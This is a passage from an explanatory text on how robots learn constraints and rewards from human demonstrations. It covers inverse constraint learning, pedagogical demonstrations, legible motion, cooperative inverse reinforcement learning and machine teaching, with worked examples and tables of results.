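The method also does not separate what is forbidden from what is impossible. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates by more than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits count as constraints. If an engineer copied both into a car with a stronger engine, that car would obey an acceleration limit that no longer served a purpose.

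If the learner can combine bans freely, it will forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do, because that makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. Scobee and Sastry therefore build up the constraint from simple bans, each on a single state, action or feature of the environment. At each step, the learner considers only bans that no demonstration breaks, and adds the one that excludes the largest share of the routes it would otherwise predict. It stops when another ban would hardly improve the match between its predictions and the demonstrations.

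In a test on a nine-by-nine grid, simulated demonstrators travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the learner correctly identified constraints of all three kinds. It missed a constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that someone heading for the bottom right would rarely make even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a stopping rule that let it keep adding constraints, the learner matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

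In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The learner had first inferred a reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, to learn how people walk when nothing is in the way. It correctly detected an obstacle in the middle but also marked three free positions as blocked. This method requires demonstrators who never break the rule. If one volunteer had stepped over a corner of the obstacle, the learner could not have marked that position as forbidden.

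### Shorter routes that nobody took

A learner can draw firmer conclusions from a more competent demonstrator. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the demonstrator takes the best permitted route for the task, or one that is worse by no more than a known amount. If the demonstrator is optimal, every better route that is physically possible must contain at least one forbidden state, although the learner doesn't know which one.

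Suppose the shortest way from the kitchen to the front door leads through the pantry and then the study, but a woman goes through the hall instead. The pantry, the study, or both must be forbidden. If she fetches flour from the pantry the next day, the study must be the forbidden room.

Chou and colleagues' program generates many routes that score better than the demonstrated ones, then looks for a map of forbidden positions that blocks all of these routes but none of the demonstrated ones. A better-scoring route is most informative when it differs from a demonstration at a single point, because the rest of the route is known to be safe and so the new point must be forbidden.

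A five-by-five grid has $2^{25}$ possible maps, about 34 million. Chou and colleagues counted how many remained after up to four demonstrations around a U-shaped forbidden area.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps that fit the demonstrated routes | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Maps that also block every cheaper route | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further demonstration could reduce the three maps to one. The maps differ at two positions, and no journey in the grid has a better route that passes through only one of them.

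Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit, which is that the learner can be certain only about the outer layer of a forbidden area, to a depth of one step of movement. Any route into the interior has to cross that layer, so the layer alone is enough to explain why nobody took such a route. This would not affect a ground robot, but a drone that could fly over the edge would have no way to determine whether it was allowed to land inside. Straight routes reveal even less when the goal is to minimize distance, because no shorter route exists.

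People rarely take the best possible route, so Chou and colleagues also recorded human drivers in a simulator. They treated any route at least 10% better than the recorded one as certainly unsafe, and gave slightly better routes a lower probability of being unsafe. The learner still found a useful map, but its error was the largest in any of their experiments.

### How other tasks remove false bans

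A learner that has seen only one task may mistake everything outside that task for a violation. After watching somebody make toast, for example, a robot might refuse to go near the sink. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain how this happens in methods that use neural networks. These methods alternate between training the best policy that the current constraint allows and choosing the constraint that penalises this policy most heavily compared with the demonstrator. If training includes an entropy bonus, the policy occasionally visits every state it can reach. The learner can then separate the policy from the demonstrator most sharply by banning every state that the demonstrator did not visit.

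The remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraints. A demonstration of washing up shows that using the sink is allowed, while a rule against breaking plates applies across tasks. The learner has to know the reward for each task, and it searches for one constraint that explains all the demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but the true constraint penalised it for doing so. A learner that saw demonstrations for only one goal inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten possible tasks. Training a separate network on each task and combining their outputs didn't work either. When the learner trained one network on data from all ten tasks, it approximately recovered the walls.

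Recovering a constraint exactly takes much more. Kim and colleagues prove that the learner needs as many different optimal demonstrators as there are pairs of states and actions, which is 400 for a house with 100 positions and four moves. The constraint must also stop each of them from earning more reward. They consider this goal unrealistic and prove a weaker guarantee. If the tasks are a random sample and the learner sees enough of them, its policies on new tasks from the same source will, on average, be almost as safe and successful as the demonstrator's. This average guarantees little about a rare task, such as putting out a fire.

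### Failure and the point of no return

Even with many tasks, a learner may recover a rule other than the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator's rule is not to hit a wall. A car travelling towards the wall at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. A safe driver will never be 30 metres from the wall at that speed, so the learner may treat that state as forbidden, although the car has not hit anything yet.

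*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning recovers a set of states called the backward reachable tube, rather than the failures themselves, which control engineers call the *failure set*. The tube includes the failure set and every other state from which the agent can no longer avoid failure.

The core of the proof is short:

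1. A demonstrator who never fails also never enters a state from which failure is inevitable.
2. A demonstrator who avoids all those states also never fails, because the failures are among them.
3. The rules "don't hit the wall" and "don't get to where you can't avoid hitting the wall" therefore allow exactly the same policies, so no safe demonstration can favour one over the other.
4. Now compare the demonstrator with an unconstrained learner that visits every state. The best classifier for telling their states apart gives each state $s$ the score

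$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes. If the demonstrator visits every state that is still safe, those are exactly the states of inevitable failure.

The final condition rarely holds for people. A driver who always begins braking 60 metres from the wall leaves no evidence that braking at 50 metres would also have been safe, so the learner may treat that as forbidden too. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of many tasks can together cover more of the safe states.

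Their experiments used a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the car could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. For the less agile car, the learner inferred a forbidden region noticeably larger than the obstacle and similar to the region of inevitable failure, which the researchers had calculated separately. For the agile car, the inferred region was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that the frequent use of agile systems in earlier research gave the impression that learners recover the failure set.

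The difference matters when the constraint is reused on a different machine. Suppose an engineer takes the ban learned from the car that needs 40 metres to stop and applies it to a car that needs only 20. The ban will keep the new car from being 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, so it will brake earlier than it needs to.

In the other direction, the weaker car inherits a ban that covers only the last 20 metres at that speed. If it only checks whether its present state is banned, it will accept being 30 metres away and hit the wall at 10 m/s. If it plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes, it will find that it can't avoid the banned states from there, and will start braking at 40 metres. If the weaker car's inevitable failures include all those of the other car, as Qadri and colleagues assume, any plan that avoids the weaker car's own inevitable failures also avoids the smaller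 set it inherited. Their claim that a weaker car would be too cautious if it inherited its constraint from a moderately agile one therefore does not follow.

To recover the original rule, they propose collecting demonstrations from bodies with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. As bodies with better brakes were added, this forbidden region would shrink towards the wall. They leave this for future work.

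### A ban or a high price

A person who obeys a rule can also look like someone who dislikes what it forbids. Suppose a household allows people to cross the rug on at most one trip in five, to save wear. Someone who values the rug route 2 more than the hallway, and has an entropy weight of 1, would cross the rug on 88% of trips without the rule and 20% with it. If they had no rule to follow but disliked crossing the rug enough to lower the route's value by 3.39, they would also cross it on 20% of trips.

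Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under mild conditions and with an entropy bonus, a demonstrator who must keep the average of some quantity below a limit acts exactly as if there were no limit and each unit of that quantity carried a fixed penalty. But the penalty that reproduces this behavior depends on the situation. If a guest is in a hurry and the rug route is now worth 5 more than the hallway, the person with the rule still crosses the rug on 20% of trips, while the person with the penalty crosses it on 83%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that a reward with such a penalty built in may also fail when the dynamics or the limits change.

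Without an entropy bonus, the confusion can make a robot break the rule even in the original house. A person who prefers the rug and obeys the rule will cross it on exactly 20% of trips. A learner that isn't given the rule can explain this mixture only with a reward that makes the two routes equally good. A planner with that reward may cross the rug every time. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that in some constrained problems every reward that IRL could infer can lead a planner to break the constraints.

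They also prove that a single shared penalty may fail to explain the behavior of two people who follow the same rule. If one person gains 2 from crossing the rug and another gains 5, and both cross it on 20% of trips, the penalty would have to equal 2 for the first person and 5 for the second.

An absolute ban corresponds to an infinite penalty, but an agent can hardly distinguish it from a merely large one using recordings of people, because people almost never make the most serious mistakes. The difference would appear in an emergency, when breaking the rule might be worth even a large penalty.

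Most methods for learning constraints avoid part of this problem by assuming that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward. Lindner and colleagues drop that assumption. They compute the same discounted feature totals as Abbeel and Ng for each demonstrator, and allow only policies whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. If each constraint limits a weighted sum of these features, any average of safe totals also satisfies every constraint. They prove that this is the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the set, some constraint would fit every demonstration but forbid that policy.

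The guarantee can be very restrictive. Suppose one driver spends 10% of the time in the bus lane and never speeds, while another speeds 10% of the time and never uses the bus lane. The robot is allowed to do each for 5% of the time, but it isn't allowed to avoid both, because the method doesn't assume that less speeding is safer, and neither driver has shown that avoiding both is allowed.

Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour can't generalise in any meaningful way and might do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that this loss in performance disappears as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstrator is optimal or nearly so and that new tasks resemble the old ones. Kim and colleagues rely on the designer to supply a reasonable class of possible constraints, so their robot can judge some behaviour safe without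 having seen it. Lindner and colleagues treat all unseen behaviour as unsafe, so their robot needs far more varied demonstrations before it can do much.

### Finding the boundary without crossing it

Demonstrators reveal the most about a constraint when it forces them to change their route. If the woman walks through the middle of a large hall, the learner finds out little about the display cabinets along the walls. If she has to get from one side of a cabinet to the other, her path will follow its edge.

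In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner sets such tasks itself. It models the forbidden region with a measure of uncertainty at each point, and draws several plausible boundaries from the model. On each boundary, it finds the point where the uncertainty is highest, then chooses a start and a goal so that the best route between them will probably touch the boundary there, and asks for a demonstration. The point of contact shows where the boundary lies, and the bend in the route shows which direction the boundary faces.

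In tests with a simulated wheeled robot, a simulated quadcopter and a real seven-joint robot arm, this gave more accurate constraints than choosing starts and goals at random. The demonstrator never has to do anything unsafe. However, someone must be able to set up the tasks, and the learner can only test boundaries that lie between a possible start and a possible goal.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates negative examples from the existing demonstrations. Other methods that work from fixed data need recordings of behaviour that may break the constraint, which can be dangerous to collect. The learner first models how the system moves near the demonstrated states. It then uses this model to generate slightly different behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour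 as a probable violation, since a good demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it.

Zhang and colleagues combine this with a test from optimisation theory. When behaviour is optimal and unconstrained, no small change can increase the reward. If a small change would increase the reward but the demonstrator doesn't make it, a constraint must apply at that point. They report that, on simulated robots, their method led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that also use fixed data, and needed less data.

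The method treats behaviour that would have earned more reward than the demonstrations as forbidden, which is reliable only if the demonstrator would have taken any better option that was allowed. If a shopper never noticed the cheaper peanuts, the method would wrongly infer that buying them was forbidden. It also can't discover a ban on pouring bleach into the fish tank, because that would earn no reward and the method generates only behaviour that earns more than the demonstrations.

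### Showing what not to do

To learn that an act that earns no reward is forbidden, the learner needs direct negative evidence. People can provide some of this evidence without words by demonstrating a failure, correcting the learner or penalizing it.

Suppose a failed run passes through five positions that the robot has never seen, each of which may be allowed or forbidden. There are 32 possible combinations. If the robot learns only that the run broke a rule, it can exclude just one of them, the combination in which all five positions are allowed. If it instead receives a penalty as soon as it enters a forbidden position, and the first penalty comes at the third position, it knows that the first two are allowed and the third is forbidden, which leaves four possible combinations for the last two.

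A failed demonstration can show things that no safe one can. If a car with weak brakes starts 30 metres from a wall and hits it, the recording shows that the failure is the collision and that the earlier states only led to it. Someone can also stage a failure that a competent person would have no reason to commit. But the label "failed" may cover both breaking a cup and serving cold tea, even if only breaking the cup is forbidden. Staging real harm is usually unacceptable, so demonstrations of harmful failures mostly have to come from simulators, harmless substitutes or accidents.

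A correction shows the robot roughly when it went wrong and gives it an allowed alternative. If the person is watching constantly, the absence of a correction is also evidence, as in repeated IRL, where the person stepped in only if the robot's proposal was bad enough. But people tend to intervene early, so someone who takes the wheel 60 metres from the wall may teach the robot that a position is forbidden even though it could easily have stopped from there.

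A penalty shows exactly when the robot did something wrong, but an agent that maximises reward will accept the penalty whenever doing so leaves it with more reward overall. If entering the study loses the robot 5 points but avoids a loss of 8, it will enter. To turn the penalty into a constraint, the designer has to specify for the learning program that a penalty of this kind marks something the robot must never do.

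None of these methods can cover every possible act, so the learner also needs a default for the rest. It can allow whatever nobody has forbidden (*default permission*) or forbid whatever nobody has allowed (*default prohibition*). In *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017), Gerald Gaus and Shaun Nichols taught participants a set of rules and then asked about acts that the rules didn't mention. Participants who had learned prohibitions tended to treat the unmentioned acts as permitted, while those who had learned permissions tended to treat them as forbidden.

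This makes sense if the teacher is trying to be complete, since someone listing what is forbidden would presumably have included anything else that was forbidden. The woman cleaning the flat was not trying to list what is allowed, so her demonstration does not imply that everything else is forbidden, though a person might read it that way because demonstrations resemble a list of permissions. Unless she deliberately shows that something is safe, the robot can learn nothing from her silence about the extinguisher.

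A designer can have the robot weigh each unfamiliar act separately instead of choosing one default for all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a household forbids some act the robot has never seen, and that breaking the rule would be as bad as losing 1,000. The expected loss is then 10, so the robot should leave the act alone if it would gain 5 and go ahead if it would gain 50. Using the extinguisher in a burning kitchen easily passes this test. The demonstrations barely affect the calculation, because they leave the 1% nearly unchanged for acts like these. The calculation also lets a large enough gain outweigh a possible ban, which a true constraint would not allow. But if the robot treated breaking every possible ban as an infinite loss, it could never do anything that it had not seen somebody do.

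## Demonstrations chosen to teach

If the woman cleaning the flat knew that a robot would learn from her, she could step onto the balcony and straight back in, just to show that the balcony is allowed. That would be a *pedagogical demonstration*, which the demonstrator chooses in order to teach the learner and not only to do the task well. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook alone in the kitchen simply washes their hands after touching the raw meat, but a cook with a pupil makes sure that the pupil sees the washing, because it signals that raw chicken shouldn't touch other food.

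### Doing, observing and showing

Ho and colleagues' model has three steps. It starts with someone who is only doing the task. This person has the reward function $R$ and is Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of a whole trajectory $j$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

$$P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R).$$

Next comes an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The observer uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each reward is, as in Bayesian IRL:

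$$P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j) \propto P(R)\,P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R).$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the observer then scales the results so that they add up to 1 over all the candidate rewards.

Finally, a teacher predicts what the observer will conclude from each trajectory, and favours those that make the true reward look probable:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

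This time the values must sum to 1 over all trajectories. The number $\alpha$ sets how selective the teacher is. When $\alpha$ is zero, the teacher picks trajectories at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the teacher becomes more likely to pick the most informative one.

For example, suppose a woman wants to show a robot that the tea is in the left cupboard, and the robot considers the left and right cupboards equally likely. She can cross the room through the middle, along the left wall or along the right wall. For each path, the table gives the probability that someone just fetching tea would take it, what an observer would conclude from it, and how often a teacher would choose it.

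| Path | Fetching from the left | Fetching from the right | Observer's belief in the left | Teacher of "left", $\alpha = 1$ | Teacher of "left", $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Left wall | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Right wall | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.003 |

A person fetching tea from the left cupboard walks through the middle with probability 0.5, and a person going to the right cupboard does so with probability 0.4. Seeing someone take the middle path therefore raises the observer's belief that they are going to the left cupboard only from 0.5 to $0.5/(0.5+0.4) = 0.56$. People going to the left cupboard walk along the left wall less often, but people going to the right cupboard very rarely do, so seeing that path raises the belief to 0.86, and the teacher prefers it. On average, the observer's belief in the left cupboard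 ends up at 0.59 after watching someone simply fetch tea, and at 0.82 after watching the teacher.

Teaching doesn't always change the demonstrator's behaviour. If the tea were in the right cupboard, the path along the right wall would be both the most usual and the most informative.

Ho and colleagues prove that two equally short routes to a goal can differ in how strongly they indicate that goal. If one route begins with a step that also suits another goal, people with that other goal will take the step more often, so it is weaker evidence of the first goal.

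The formula for showing has no penalty for effort, so this teacher would make a long detour for a tiny gain in the observer's belief. A later account, *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes *instrumental* goals, such as getting a child's shoes tied, from *belief-directed* goals, such as having the child learn to tie them. Its demonstrator plans for both and has to balance them. If people fetching tea choose between whole paths with $\beta = 1$, the path along the left wall is worth $\ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51$ less than the one through the middle. It raises the observer's belief by 0.30, so the woman should take it only if she values complete certainty in the observer at more than about $0.51/0.30 = 1.7$.

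### What people do when they show a task

Ho and colleagues tested the original model on people recruited online. In the first experiment, 59 participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some received a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others received a bonus based on how well a partner who didn't know the right goal did after seeing their moves. To reach a goal at the upper right, a participant could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first could also lead to a goal at the lower right, so going up first made the goal clearer.

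On the trials where such a choice existed, participants who were showing took the clearer path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, against 1.05 for those who were only doing the task. They did so even though the clearer path was hardly necessary, since entering a goal already revealed which one it was. Those who were showing also swerved more often on the way to the lower right goal, which the model had not predicted. They may have been trying to signal that they were heading straight for it.

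In the second experiment, people had to teach something that a single arrival can't reveal. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or dangerous, meaning it took away 2 points. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round with a reward. The 58 participants in the analysis first played as learners with all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours. Then, knowing which colours were safe, they played either for their own points alone or also for the points that another person would win after watching them.

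People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing how to do it visited a wider range of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and circled back over tiles they had already crossed, revisiting 1.38 positions on average compared with 0.10 for those doing the task. These detours make sense as teaching because walking over orange and cyan tiles but around purple ones gives information about all three colours, which walking only on white tiles would not. Both groups earned about the same number of points, since crossing a safe tile carried no penalty. The experiment therefore shows how people teach when teaching doesn't reduce their reward, but not how much reward they would give up to teach.

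The researchers also gave the recordings to an existing algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, which does not account for teaching. It inferred the true reward more accurately from showing than from doing, whether the trajectories came from people or from the two models. The researchers had allowed only the goal to have a positive reward. Without that restriction, the algorithm could have attributed the circling to a positive reward for coloured tiles.

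### Motion that reveals its goal

Roboticists have studied the same choice with the roles reversed, so that a robot moves and a person watches. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes *predictable* motion, which an observer who knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. In the tea example, the middle path is the most predictable way to the left cupboard, and the path along the left wall is the most legible. The paper's experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

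Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes a robot arm reaching for one of two objects. When the arm swings out further to the right than it needs to, people can tell sooner that it is reaching for the object on the right. This exaggeration emerged when the designers optimised the motion so that observers would correctly infer the arm's target, and was not programmed directly.

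Exaggerating a motion to make its goal clearer works only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far the optimised motion could depart from what people expect. Novice observers understood the robot's goal better when the motion stayed within this limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them much less confident.

For example, a wild swing might have a probability of 0.001 if the robot wants the object on the left and 0.00001 if it wants the one on the right. An observer who considers only these two goals will be 99% sure that the robot wants the left one. But if the observer also thinks there is a 2% chance that the robot is broken, and a broken robot would make such a swing one time in ten, the observer will be about 80% sure that it is broken.

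### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The models so far assume that someone has decided to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a person who cares only about the task would do so. It describes a game, called CIRL, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot therefore gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it.

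"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives two objections to using ordinary IRL to align a robot with a person's values. First, a robot that watches somebody make coffee should learn to help that person get coffee, not to want coffee itself. Second, the most efficient way to make coffee is a poor lesson, since it doesn't show where the spare coffee is or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate.

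In their main example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially believes that every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and it expects the human to make whichever items are worth most.

Let $\theta$ be 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

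1. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth $2 \times 0.51 = 1.02$.
2. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$ to the human. The total is 46.92.
3. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

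The human gives up 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.1 on the second. The robot's estimate of 0.5 is still slightly wrong, but it is much closer to 0.49 than 0.25 is. Making two staples leads to a total reward of $92(1-\theta)$ and making one of each leads to 51, so making one of each is better whenever $\theta$ lies between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignores the robot would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The example shows that acting optimally is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects optimal behaviour.

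To find good demonstrations in larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\theta$, and choose the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's feature totals, and $\phi_\theta$ is the average totals the robot would expect from a demonstrator with the true weights. The first term rewards doing the task well. The second penalises any difference between the demonstration's feature totals and those the robot would need to see to infer the right weights, and $\eta$ scales this penalty.

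They tested this in a grid where the human drove the robot before it had to act alone from a random position. In one case with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the instructive demonstrations gave the robot lower regret and a more accurate estimate of the reward than the expert ones did. The gain in accuracy was larger with three features than with ten.

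Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be somewhat noisy. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between the many rewards that share the same best trajectory.

The demonstrators in this experiment were programs that knew exactly how the robot would learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to adapt their demonstrations in a similar way, and recommend that designers allow for it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, suggests however that for complicated robot tasks, people may find it easier to perform the task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher has to think about both the task and how the robot learns.

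### The fewest demonstrations that suffice

A teacher may want to use as few demonstrations as possible. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, developed a method for choosing them when the demonstrator always acts optimally and the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, no other action $b$ can be better, so the weights $w$ must satisfy

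$$w^\top\big(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ gives the discounted feature totals from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Each such inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two with a flat boundary through the origin, and the learner keeps the half that contains the true weights. These halves are called *half-spaces*.

In one of their tasks, a robot on another planet uses ten times as much battery on dark ground as on light ground. The learner has to find this ratio, $c$. If we ignore discounting, a robot that walks over 3 light squares to avoid 2 dark ones shows only that $2c \ge 3$, so $c$ is at least 1.5. If it walks over 19 light squares to avoid the same 2 dark ones, $c$ must be at least 9.5. If it crosses the 2 dark squares rather than go around over 21 light ones, $c$ can be at most 10.5. Two well-chosen trips therefore reveal the ratio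 to within 0.5. The most informative trips start where the alternatives are almost equally good.

Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm estimates what share of the possible weights each trip would exclude, and repeatedly picks the trip that excludes the most. In two tasks with a single target, one demonstration was enough. Demonstrations from random starting points also followed the optimal policy, but the learner needed about 16 times as many to do equally well. In two other tasks, the robot could head for either of two targets, and one trip was not enough because a dislike of one target could explain a trip to the other. In those tasks, the learner needed about eight times as many demonstrations from random starting points as it did when the algorithm chose them.

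Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this method often stops too soon. If the demonstrations include two equally good actions in the same state, the two inequalities combine into an equation, and the remaining weights form a flat slice with no volume. The algorithm treats zero volume as complete certainty, although the slice may contain many rewards that call for different behaviour.

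Their own method does not use volumes. It finds all the half-spaces that the complete optimal policy would reveal, removes any that the others already imply, and then repeatedly picks the demonstration that reveals the most of those still missing. This is a version of the *set cover* problem, which is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. They compared the two methods on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features, using demonstrations of one state and one action each.

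| Method | Demonstrations chosen | Regret | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 s |

About 17 well-chosen actions were therefore enough to teach almost the whole policy. Brown and Niekum state that any non-constant reward that satisfies all the half-spaces leads to no regret. This claim also needs an exception for ties. In the small building with the doorway, a reward of 1 at both B and D isn't constant and fits the demonstrator's route, but it makes the detour equally good, so a planner might choose the detour.

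They also used these teaching sets as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions, since a teacher who knows the answer can usually choose better examples than a learner who doesn't. In 100 random grids, a learner that asked about the states where it was most uncertain what to do did no better than one that asked at random. A learner that asked about the states where it risked losing the most came close to the teacher's set.

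### Rewards that teaching cannot separate

These few demonstrations teach the policy but don't identify the reward. Brown and Niekum measure success by regret because a teacher who always acts optimally in one environment can't distinguish between rewards that share an optimal policy. In the small building, the best teaching set is a single walk through the doorway, which gives the learner only one inequality to constrain four unknown rewards.

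A teacher who sometimes departs from the optimal policy can convey more about the reward. In the building with three routes, an optimal teacher can never show that the detour is better than the garden. But if the learner expects a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 10$, the teacher can imitate one, taking the doorway on 70 trips out of 100, the detour on 29 and the garden on one. The teacher loses an average of only 0.03 in reward per trip. Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula, this works because the demonstrations match what the learner would expect from a noisy demonstrator pursuing the true reward.

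Even this teacher can't remove the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. In Ho and colleagues' second step, $P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)$ is the same for a reward and its shaped version for every trajectory, so nothing the teacher does in that environment can change the observer's relative belief in the two. Telling them apart would require a different environment or a learner that interprets the demonstration differently.

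A teacher may also want to convey how the environment works rather than what to aim for. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) considers a teacher who can follow different policies to teach different parts of the environment. A demonstrator with one fixed policy might never visit some of those parts.

### What the teacher must know about the learner

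How much a demonstration tells a learner depends on which alternatives the learner is considering. In the tea example, the woman took the path along the left wall because the robot was considering only two cupboards as her goal. Suppose the robot also thought she might be going to a window on the left, and that people going to the window take the left wall 65% of the time, the middle 30% and the right wall 5%. With equal priors, the path along the left wall would leave the robot 65% sure that she wants the window and only 30% sure that she wants the left cupboard. She would do better to walk through the middle, which would make the robot 42% sure that she wants the left cupboard.

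*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) studies a teacher who sees the learner's current policy before choosing each demonstration, like a driving instructor who demonstrates parking after seeing that a student can't park. After each demonstration, the learner increases its reward weights for features that appear more in the demonstration than in its own behaviour. A teacher who knows this rule and the learner's current weights picks the demonstration that will bring the weights closest to the target.

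Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed then grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. They assume the teacher always has a demonstration that moves the weights in nearly the right direction, which isn't guaranteed because the teacher can show only what the optimal policy could produce. They also tested a teacher who didn't know how the learner updates its weights and had only a noisy estimate of its policy. In a simulated driving task, this teacher did almost as well as the all-knowing teacher, and both taught much faster than one who picked demonstrations at random.

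No choice of demonstrations helps if the learner can't represent what the teacher cares about. If a robot records only distances and not the colour of the ground, it can't learn from any number of trips that the teacher wants to avoid dark ground. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, define *teaching risk* as a measure of how bad a policy could be while still looking optimal to a learner with the wrong features. When this risk is small, standard IRL methods can find a nearly optimal policy. When it is large, they propose that the teacher first give the learner better features.

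Differences in perception also affect whether to demonstrate or explain. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative game to compare teaching by demonstration with teaching in words, both when teacher and learner perceived things the same way and when they didn't. Differences in perception harmed teaching in words more than demonstration. If the learner sees colours differently, the instruction "avoid the red ones" may fail, but the learner can still see which objects the teacher picks up. However, demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

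### How well people teach

Cakmak and Lopes also asked 80 people to teach the robot on the other planet. Participants chose where a trip should start, and the computer drew the optimal path from there, so they could not make mistakes in the task. Half were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half also received a short explanation advising them to show every type of ground and to start where several routes were good.

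| Task | Optimal teachers, no guidance | Optimal teachers, guidance | Uncertainty left, no guidance | Uncertainty left, guidance | Uncertainty left, best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target, equal ground | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One target, dark ground costly | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two targets, equal treasure | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
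| Two targets, unequal treasure | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

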